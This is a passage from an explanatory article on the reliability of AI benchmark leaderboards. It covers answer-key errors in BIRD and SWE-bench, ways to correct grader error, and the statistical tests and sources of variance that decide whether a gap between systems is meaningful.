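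The second version also fails, since it produces negative scores. A grader that passed 11.65% of unsolved tasks would have given even the do-nothing agent a score of about 11.65%, but that agent scored 0%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. This was safe there because the study's grader seldom made false passes, but on BIRD the negative scores are a sign that the assumption is wrong.

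Only the third version gives believable results at the low end of the scores. Of the many ways to write a wrong query, few return the same rows as a wrong reference. This no longer holds if a system makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references.

All three versions keep the published order, so none of them could put right a wrong ranking.

### Why one audit has two error rates

The 11.65% comes from an audit by the company Arcwise. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, the 2026 study that repaired BIRD questions, cites the spreadsheet from that audit for an error rate of 32.3%.

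Both figures appear to come from Mini-Dev, an official BIRD subset with 498 distinct questions, since 161 is 32.3% of 498 and 58 is 11.65%. The model report by Zhu and colleagues describes a random sample of 500 tasks, but 11.65% of 500 is not a whole number. BIRD's makers picked the Mini-Dev questions, so the subset wasn't a random sample, and its error rate may not hold for all 1,534 development questions.

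The two counts probably differ because they cover different faults. Zhu and colleagues count incorrect reference queries. The 2026 study counts an example as faulty if anything in it is wrong, including an ambiguous question or a mistake in the background information. The study then found faults that Arcwise had missed, which raised the rate to 52.8%.

Putting these later rates into the formulas shows how little they can bear:

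| Error rate used for e | Leader, BIRD formula | Do-nothing agent, BIRD formula | Leader, equal error on solved and unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.65% | 69.1% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| 32.3% | 58.8% | 32.3% | 120% |
| 52.8% | 48.6% | 52.8% | −395% |

At 52.8%, the BIRD formula reverses the leaderboard and ranks the do-nothing agent above the leader. But a faulty example doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. An incorrect reference query can return the right rows from a particular database, and an ambiguous question may still lead most agents to the intended answer. So a buyer who reads in an audit that half the answer key is wrong can't use that figure as the chance of a wrong verdict.

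### What happened when researchers corrected BIRD

Tengjun Jin, Yoojin Choi, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, of the University of Illinois, wrote *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. All but Choi had also worked on the checklist, so they were partly testing their own earlier correction.

The researchers first built a reviewing agent on OpenAI's o3 model. For each Mini-Dev question, it ran small queries on the database to test the reference answer, then wrote a report. It flagged 274 questions, and the researchers confirmed faults in 228 of them. They then looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases and added the ones Arcwise had found, for a total of 263 faulty examples. Some are clear errors, such as a reference query that counts pupils from kindergarten onwards when the question asks about grades 1 to 12. Another query is meant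 to find the slowest lap in a motor race but sorts the times as text, so 11 minutes comes before 2. Other faults are matters of interpretation, such as a question about "the doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers drew 100 examples at random from the full development set and corrected the 48 that had faults, many of them in more than one way. They changed 41 reference queries, reworded 19 questions, fixed the background information in 17 examples and added data in six, where a wrong query had been returning the right answer by luck. They then ran the 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard that they could reproduce.

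Scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms. Kang, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, gives the average change as 9.6 points in accuracy and five places in rank. These agents are among those that moved furthest:

| Agent | Rank before correction (of 16) | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
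| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by 3%, because most of the other agents gained more. A buyer who wanted the top open-source agent on the original questions would have chosen Contextual-SQL, which finished behind six others on the corrected questions.

CHESS rose from 62% to 81% after correction. The BIRD formula had used its published score on the full development set, 65.0%, to produce an interval of 59.1% to 63.9%. The corrected score comes from only 100 questions, so its interval is about 73% to 89%, but that is still well above the formula's. The formula also got the general direction wrong. It lowers any score above 50%, which includes most of these agents' published scores, but 12 of the 16 agents scored higher after correction.

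The other two versions do better for CHESS, at 69.6% and 73.6%, though both are still well below 81%. SFT CodeS-15B, with a published score of 58.5%, fell from 56% to 52% on the sample. For that agent, the BIRD formula's estimate of 56.5% is the closest of the three, and the version with no false passes, which is the closest for CHESS, is the furthest away at 66.2%.

### Why the errors favoured some agents

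On average, correcting the sample turned 16.4 of an agent's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. That is about 24 changed verdicts per 100 questions, or half as many as the 48 corrected examples. The averages hide large differences between agents:

| Agent | Recorded failures that became passes | Recorded passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 26 of 38 (68%) | 7 of 62 (11%) |
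| SFT CodeS-15B | 9 of 44 (20%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

(The seven for CHESS follows from its totals. The paper's list of changes on corrected examples contains only four, so the other three were probably on uncorrected examples, where the agent gave a different answer when it ran again.)

A common mistake in the answer key explains part of the difference. Suppose a shop has three customers who placed a total of five orders. A query that joins customers to orders and counts the rows returns five. To count the customers, the query needs the word `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates. BIRD's annotators sometimes left it out, so the grader failed agents that counted correctly and passed agents that made the same mistake. Of the 12 CHESS answers that became passes when only the reference query changed, five had failed for this reason. SFT CodeS-15B lost two passes because it had also left out `DISTINCT`.

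Agents can pick up such habits from their training data. Kang describes how researchers trained a small model on 164 BIRD examples, about half of them with wrong reference queries. The model learned to leave out `DISTINCT` on new questions too, and training on the faulty examples lowered its accuracy by about 5%. The test had only 91 examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the copied mistake is easy to see in the model's queries.

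In their defence of noisy rankings, Dorner and Hardt allowed for this exception, in which a weaker model gains because it has learned the answer key's errors.

*Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* found that BIRD's error rate also varies by domain, and the 2026 study cites that paper's rate of 49% for financial questions. A bank and a sports club reading the same leaderboard may therefore need different corrections.

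### How far to trust the corrected order

The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was only 0.32, where 0 would mean no relationship. The original 100 questions had ranked the agents much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85, so the sample was reasonably typical. But with only 16 agents, the 0.32 estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, which is consistent with anything from a slightly reversed order to a fairly similar one.

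Individual ranks are also uncertain. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a few questions can change the order of agents in the middle of the table. In an earlier, smaller study, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues reran five methods and found moves of up to three places. The evidence that the errors changed the order is strong, particularly for CHESS, but it doesn't establish that CHESS is the best of the 16 agents.

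The researchers also tried correcting only the reference queries and keeping BIRD's original questions. When people made these changes, the resulting order had a correlation of just 0.59 with the order after the full correction. When the reviewing agent proposed them, the correlation was 0.73, which the researchers attributed to the agent assuming that ambiguities in the questions had already been settled. Rewording an ambiguous question makes the task easier for agents, so some of the gains after full correction come from clearer instructions and don't show that the old grader was wrong. A company whose staff ask vague questions may care more about results on the original wording.

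The full correction also required the researchers to reach agreement with a reviewer built on o3. That may have favoured agents that interpret questions much as o3 does, although the researchers made the final decisions.

Buyers can at least look directly at scores on corrected questions. The Illinois researchers released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, one with only the reference queries changed and one with the ambiguities resolved as well. The researchers behind the 52.8% figure also fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on verified BIRD training data. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports that the fine-tuned model scored 88.55% on the version with only the reference queries changed, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. That shows the value of clean training data, but the model had practised on BIRD's kind of question,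 so the two general models might do just as well or better on a buyer's own databases.

### Checking a sample of each system's runs

Researchers who use a model as the grader often measure its error rates instead of assuming them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method in which people decide whether each answer in a sample, called the calibration set, is correct. The grader judges the same answers. q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader passed, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it failed. The Rogan-Gladen formula then uses q₁ and q₀ to correct the score on the full benchmark.

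*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The grader recognised 87.1% of 70 similar pairs and rejected 96.8% of 94 dissimilar ones. With those rates, a raw figure of 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.032) / 0.839, or 8.1%. The researchers also allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, which the BIRD formula does not do. They recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both rates at random each time, so the intervals also reflect the small size of the calibration set.

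The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. The formula divides any chance error in the score by its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A margin of error of 2 points becomes 2.5 points when the denominator is 0.8 and 10 points when it is 0.2. Uncertainty about the grader's error rates would widen both margins. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method requires a grader that does better than random guessing.

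Using the same error rates for several systems also assumes that the grader is as likely to misjudge one system's answers as another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this judge invariance. In the study of reviewers, the calibration pairs all involved AI reviews, but the researchers applied the error rates to pairs of human reviews too, based on what they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

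BIRD shows how badly the assumption that error rates are the same across systems can fail. If the corrected verdicts are taken as the truth, the original grader failed 32% of CHESS's correct answers and passed 37% of its incorrect ones. For SFT CodeS-15B, the rates were 17% and 27%. Using SFT CodeS-15B's error rates to correct CHESS's original score of 62% would give 63%, but its corrected score was 81%. Using CHESS's error rates to correct SFT CodeS-15B's original score of 56% would give 62%, but its corrected score was 52%. These rates come from small numbers of answers, and the reworded questions complicate them, but errors of 18 and 10 points are too large to ignore when choosing between two systems.

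The safer approach is to check a sample of each system's own answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an estimator that does this:

corrected score = true score on the checked sample + λ × (grader's score on the full benchmark − grader's score on the checked sample)

Here λ is a weight that the researcher chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find that a system truly solved 78 of 100 sampled tasks, and the grader passed it on 70 of the same 100 and on 74% of the whole benchmark. With λ equal to 1, the corrected score is 78 + (74 − 70), or 82%. If the grader treats another system differently, that system's checked sample will reflect it. The drawback is that people have to check a new sample for every system on the shortlist.

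### SWE-bench, where most of the order held

Uneven errors don't always disturb a ranking as much as they did on BIRD. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for software repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests without fixing the problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the agent's repair and the developers' own. When the repairs behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

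Yu and colleagues found tests that were too weak to catch some wrong fixes in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at the same places, and one agent's fix passed it but failed when only one input had a gap. Yu and colleagues also corrected the program that read the test results, which had sometimes mistaken a line of description for the name of a test.

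| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs wrongly marked as passing | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |
| Largest drop in any agent's score | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Largest change in position | 3 places | 2 places |

(An appendix to the checklist paper assigns the 40.9% to Verified and the 24.4% to Lite. The figures in the table follow Yu and colleagues, whose full leaderboards confirm them.)

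The share of changed ranks overstates the effect of the correction. Most changes were swaps between neighbours, and some came only from how the tables list agents with tied scores. The rank correlation between the old and new positions is above 0.99 for both benchmarks. The correction did matter at the top of SWE-bench Verified, where Amazon's agent had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

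This ranking was more stable than BIRD's because the correction was smaller and the agents' scores were more spread out. Removing wrong passes lowered the average agent's score by only about 1.3 points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified, while scores ranged from below 1% to about 50%. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a large error can't move an agent from 5% to 45%. On BIRD, the correction changed about a quarter of the verdicts, and many of the agents had similar scores.

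Yu and colleagues' corrected table still isn't the true order. They retested only repairs that had passed, so every correction lowered a score. OpenAI later found tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected working solutions, and Yu and colleagues' method, UTBoost, could not have detected these errors. UTBoost also can't examine a task unless at least one agent has passed it, which ruled out about a quarter of the tasks in Lite and a fifth of those in Verified.

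### Bounds that assume nothing about where the errors fall

A buyer who doesn't know which systems the errors favoured can still work out the worst case. If the verdict could be wrong on a share e of the tasks, and nothing is known about which ones, the wrong verdicts might all be false passes or all be false failures. The true score on the benchmark's tasks therefore lies between p₀ − e and p₀ + e, where p₀ is the reported score, and can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With e at 11.65%, the bounds for the BIRD leader are 63.3% and 86.6%. This range contains all three of the conflicting corrections, but it is 23 points wide before any allowance for sampling error.

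The bounds on the gap between two systems are even wider. If A passed a faulty task and B failed it, the correct results might be the reverse, and the gap would change by two tasks. In the worst case, a lead survives only if it is more than twice the share of faulty tasks. A 5-point lead on 500 tasks is 25 tasks, so it survives any pattern of errors if no more than 12 tasks are faulty.

By this standard, the BIRD leader must be more than 23.3 points ahead of another system before we can be sure it did better. That rules out only the bottom 11 of the 61 systems and leaves a shortlist of 50, compared with 13 under the BIRD formula. Worst-case bounds like these can rule out very weak systems, but they seldom help anyone choose between good ones.

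The bounds narrow considerably if the faults cause only false passes, as with the ones UTBoost found. The true score then can't be higher than the published one, and a lead is safe when it exceeds e. Correcting the 23 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Lite could have lowered an agent's score by up to 7.7 points. No agent lost more than 2.7 points, even with the other corrections included, so the worst case can be much larger than the usual loss.

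A list of the faulty tasks narrows the range of possible true scores. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified but didn't say which they were. A system with a published score of 80.9% could therefore have a true score anywhere from 64.5% to 97.3%, a range of nearly 33 points. With the list, a reader could accept the results on the sound tasks and treat only the other 82 as unknown, which would halve the range.

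A buyer can also set limits on the grader's error rates without fixing them exactly. Suppose the buyer believes that BIRD's grader fails between 5% and 15% of correct answers and passes at most 5% of incorrect ones. The second limit looks reasonable because T5-Base scored low and the do-nothing agent scored 0%. With these limits, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the leader's true score between 77.7% and 88.1%. This range is less than half as wide as the worst-case range, but it depends on the limits being right. On the corrected sample, the grader's error rates for both CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B exceeded them.

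Even worst-case bounds hold only if the auditors found every faulty task. With Arcwise's lower error rate of 11.65%, the upper bound for CHESS was 76.7%, but it scored 81% on the corrected sample of 100 questions, a difference that the margin of error could explain. With the later error rate of 52.8%, the bounds run from 12% to 100%.

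## How large a gap must be before it counts

A published score comes from a limited set of tasks, in one scaffold, on particular machines, and often from a single run of each task. Even with a perfect grader, the score moves when any of these changes. A buyer choosing between two equally priced systems can still choose the one with the higher score, but a buyer who would have to pay more for the leader, or switch to it, needs to know whether its lead is larger than the variation from these sources.

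### Why checking for overlap sets the bar too high

Two systems' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the overlap check that many readers use is too strict. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, roughly the figure for a score of 80% on 1,100 tasks. Each interval extends 2.35 points either side of the score, so the intervals overlap unless the gap is above 4.7 points. A smaller gap can be significant because chance is unlikely to push one score far up and the other far down at the same time. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points, and a gap of 3.3 points is significant at the 5% level.

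The bar drops again when both systems attempted the same tasks. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which has the standard error

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results across tasks. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both scores, so part of the luck cancels. With r at 0.5, the standard error is 1.2 points and a gap of 2.4 points is enough.

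When the grader only passes or fails each task, the calculation needs just the tasks on which the systems got different verdicts. If A alone solves a share b of the n tasks and B alone solves a share w, then

SE of the difference = √( (b + w − (b − w)²) / n )

In the earlier example of 72% against 70%, each system had its own 500 tasks, and the margin of error on the gap was 5.6 points. On a shared set of 500, the margin depends on how often the systems disagree:

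| Tasks only A solved | Tasks only B solved | Gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 1.7 points |
| 35 | 25 | 2 points | 3.0 points |
| 80 | 70 | 2 points | 4.8 points |

The lead is significant only in the first row, but a leaderboard that publishes totals would look the same in all three cases.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. At the median, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

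Kotawala also applies a stricter standard than statistical significance. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will miss significance by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors. By that standard, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test, are too close to tell apart reliably. The count rises to 6 when the calculation treats the test's 14 subjects as groups of related questions.

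### Groups of related tasks

Miller's clustered standard error handles such groups. It adds a term to the ordinary standard error:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error when the system did better than average on both questions or worse on both. The sum is close to zero if results within groups are unrelated, and each group counts as a single question if they are always identical. The adjustment raised the standard error by 10% on the reading test RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, and by far more on DROP, which has about 16 per passage.

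Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing names and numbers. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100, repeatedly drew them from fewer and fewer templates, and scored one small model on each draw:

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the full-pool score |
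|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in every row, so a reader could not have seen the loss of precision from it. A standard formula from survey research approximates that loss. With m tasks per group and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here ρ was about 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten versions per template.

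Clustered methods become unreliable when there are very few groups. When Qiu built intervals by resampling the ten templates, only 85% of them contained the full-pool score. To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from other systems' published results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly.

On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated, with a typical ρ of 0.034. This still matters to a buyer whose code comes from other projects, because if the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the benchmark's 12 projects, the formula would make the standard error of a single score about 1.5 times as large. But much of the correlation comes from some projects being harder than others, and a paired comparison removes part of that effect.

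Averaging several benchmarks can hide a similar weakness. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined the equal-weight average of MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. For one family of models, GSM8K produced about 91% of the average's sampling variance. A reader who judged the average's precision by the total of 15,361 questions would therefore greatly overestimate it.

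### Benchmarks with few tasks

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals calculated by resampling the questions did no better.

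The failure is most obvious near the ends of the scale. For a system that solves 19 of 20 tasks, the ordinary interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. For one that solves all 20, it has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. It gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for a perfect score.

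The choice of formula matters much less on larger benchmarks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3% and the ordinary interval is 76.5% to 83.5%. Miller also assumes a large number of questions, so the disagreement is mainly about small benchmarks, such as τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. For paired comparisons on benchmarks this small, Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary methods also gave intervals that were too narrow, and they provide a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

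### Running the same system again

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten full passes through the 500 tasks for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting. Each combination's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied when the model's deliberate randomness was set to zero, because of small numerical differences in the serving software.

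In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens (short chunks of text) and then differed slightly in wording. One searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The range between the best and worst of ten passes exaggerates the typical error. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two passes by the same system would differ by more than about 4.2 points one time in 20. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with that much variation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two passes per system, a 2-point improvement nine, and a 1-point improvement 36.

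Those figures apply to performance on the same 500 tasks. With one run per task, the ordinary standard error already includes run-to-run variation, so adding them to it would count that variation twice. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The ordinary standard error for that score is 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks accounts for √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Averaging ten passes would reduce the 95% margin from 4.2 points to 3.1, but more passes could never bring it below 2.9.

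Miller gives a similar example for comparing two models on 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

### Machines and connections

Giving one system more computing resources than another introduces a systematic error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says the company noticed the problem when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's machines stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly, while the leaderboard's host allowed short bursts above the limit.

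Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap. The uncapped score was 6 points higher than the strict one. Up to three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, agents began solving tasks with approaches that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the installation crashes before they write any of the solution, but a model that codes the mathematics directly can still succeed.

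A second experiment ran each of 227 SWE-bench problems ten times. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

The programming interface used to reach the model can affect scores even more. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that τ-bench scores differed by 23 points between its own interface and a standard one. A buyer should treat a gap like that as a fault to fix, not as ordinary variation.

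### Changing the scaffold

Published estimates of the scaffold's effect vary widely. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differ by 22 points between two scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.5's differ by up to 15 points across four. Gemini 3 Pro's differ by at most 4 points across four scaffolds, which could easily be chance on 89 tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects larger gaps from another leaderboard, including a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, over ten passes each, so run-to-run variation can't explain the gap.

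Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences between three scaffolds that people actually use: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They tested seven models in all three and reran many of the model-scaffold combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points, judging by their 90% intervals.

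The exceptions were large and went in both directions. OpenCode trailed mini-SWE-agent by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han link this deficit to OpenCode not continuing replies that were cut off at a length limit. OpenCode led by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Some of the largest published spans involve scaffolds that were poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, after allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. Mature scaffolds may usually score within a few points of each other, but a buyer can't assume they will with a particular model.

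Whether this variation is an error depends on what the buyer is choosing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

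More tasks help little with the second problem. If V is the variance of true differences between models, U is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and the benchmark uses k scaffolds, then even unlimited tasks can't raise the reliability above

V / (V + U/k)

If U is as large as V and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. A company that plans to use its own scaffold should therefore look for results from several scaffolds. A company buying a finished product can compare the products directly.

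### Which Terminal-Bench agents the tasks can separate

A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results compared 26 agents that had at least five runs per task. It used results from before the maintainers repaired 28 of the tasks. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 24 had a gap that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as did 23% of all 325 pairs. Ranks 5 to 13 span only 5 points, from 67% to 62%. The ranking is therefore mostly reliable for agents that are far apart, but it is little help in choosing between neighbours.

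The reanalysis mistakenly called the 23% "statistically equivalent" when those gaps are only unresolved. To call two systems equivalent, one first has to decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for their difference lies within that range. Liu and Han do this. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code scored 0.2 points below OpenCode, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 1.4, so a buyer who ignores differences under 2 points can treat them as equal. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Claude Code scored 2.9 points higher, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.1. That gap is also unresolved, but it could easily be large enough to matter.

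The reanalysis has wide intervals because it treats the 89 tasks as a sample. Five attempts at one task provide much less information about a buyer's other tasks than one attempt at each of five tasks.

The grouping formula applies here too, with each task as a group of runs. The reanalysis found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between runs of the same task. With five runs per task, the standard error is then 1.7 to 2.0 times what it would be if all the runs were independent. The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks with all their runs, as *Mid-Harness* (2026) did for 98 terminal tasks with three runs each. One agent's gain of 4.76 points had an interval from −0.68 to 10.20.

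### Searching a whole leaderboard for differences

Testing many pairs produces false alarms. If the systems in 25 independent comparisons were all equally good, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For the 45 pairs within a top ten, this raises the gap needed for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.3. The Terminal-Bench reanalysis used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences reported as significant. Buyers need a correction if they scan the table for a surprising gap, but not if they chose the two systems to compare before looking at the scores.

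Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction to compare the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. None of the 45 pairs on either leaderboard differed significantly. On SWE-bench Verified, their method for grouping agents had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but no two neighbours in the top ten were more than 1.4 points apart. The benchmark separated the top agents better in September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinct groups.

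Grading errors make the ranking even less reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, a far larger correction than UTBoost's. The rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 points beyond what chance would explain, while agents next to each other in the ranking typically scored 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the grades reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction did help identify the leading agents, because it cut the group tied for first from 23 to five.

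### Why the winner's score is too high

The system at the top of a list is partly there because it was lucky. If k equally good systems each have a standard error of σ, and their scores have a correlation of r, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by

σ × √(1 − r) × Eₖ

where Eₖ is the average highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve. For ten systems, Eₖ is 1.54. If they all truly solve 80% of tasks and are tested on the same 500, with r at 0.5, the winner's score will be about 2 points too high on average.

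Searching for a good prompt has the same effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, then scored a shortlist of prompts on separate questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. In one case, tuning seemed to raise the model Yi-1.5 from 19.6% to 21.4%, but its actual score after tuning was 19.3%.

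One remedy is to split the questions repeatedly, using one part to choose among prompts and the other to score the choice. This got the direction of the change right in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the simple method. The comparison somewhat favours the splitting method, because the reference values use the same rule for weighting prompts. Even so, choosing a prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another is a sensible basic precaution.

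Buyers can't easily correct for selection that happens before release. Yang and Chen cite an earlier study's finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Arena, then released the best. With 27 variants, the Bonferroni correction raises the lead needed to claim that any one of them beats a given competitor from 1.64 standard errors (the one-sided 5% level) to 2.9. But variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them provide fewer chances of a lucky high score than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen estimate that they equal 5 to 19 independent tries, which lowers the required lead to roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

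Of 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the one ranked just below it, only three were significant even before any correction for hidden variants. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the rare lead that would otherwise look convincing. The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. After correction for 27 hidden variants, that lead remains significant only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Only the developer could check that correlation.

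### Testing the 3-point rule

Anthropic concluded from its experiments that leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards "deserve skepticism until the eval configuration is documented and matched". It based this figure on a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, plus ordinary confidence intervals that it estimated at 1 to 2 points. Those intervals are too narrow for most agent benchmarks. For a single pass through Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Getting an interval of 1 or 2 points would require very many runs and would also mean ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

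Readers may well take the rule to mean that every lead above 3 points is real, though Anthropic didn't say that. Some recent comparisons show how the rule performs when used that way. The SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 figures come from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which compares a coding model before and after extra training.

| Comparison | Tasks | Gap | Interval for the gap |
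|---|---|---|---|
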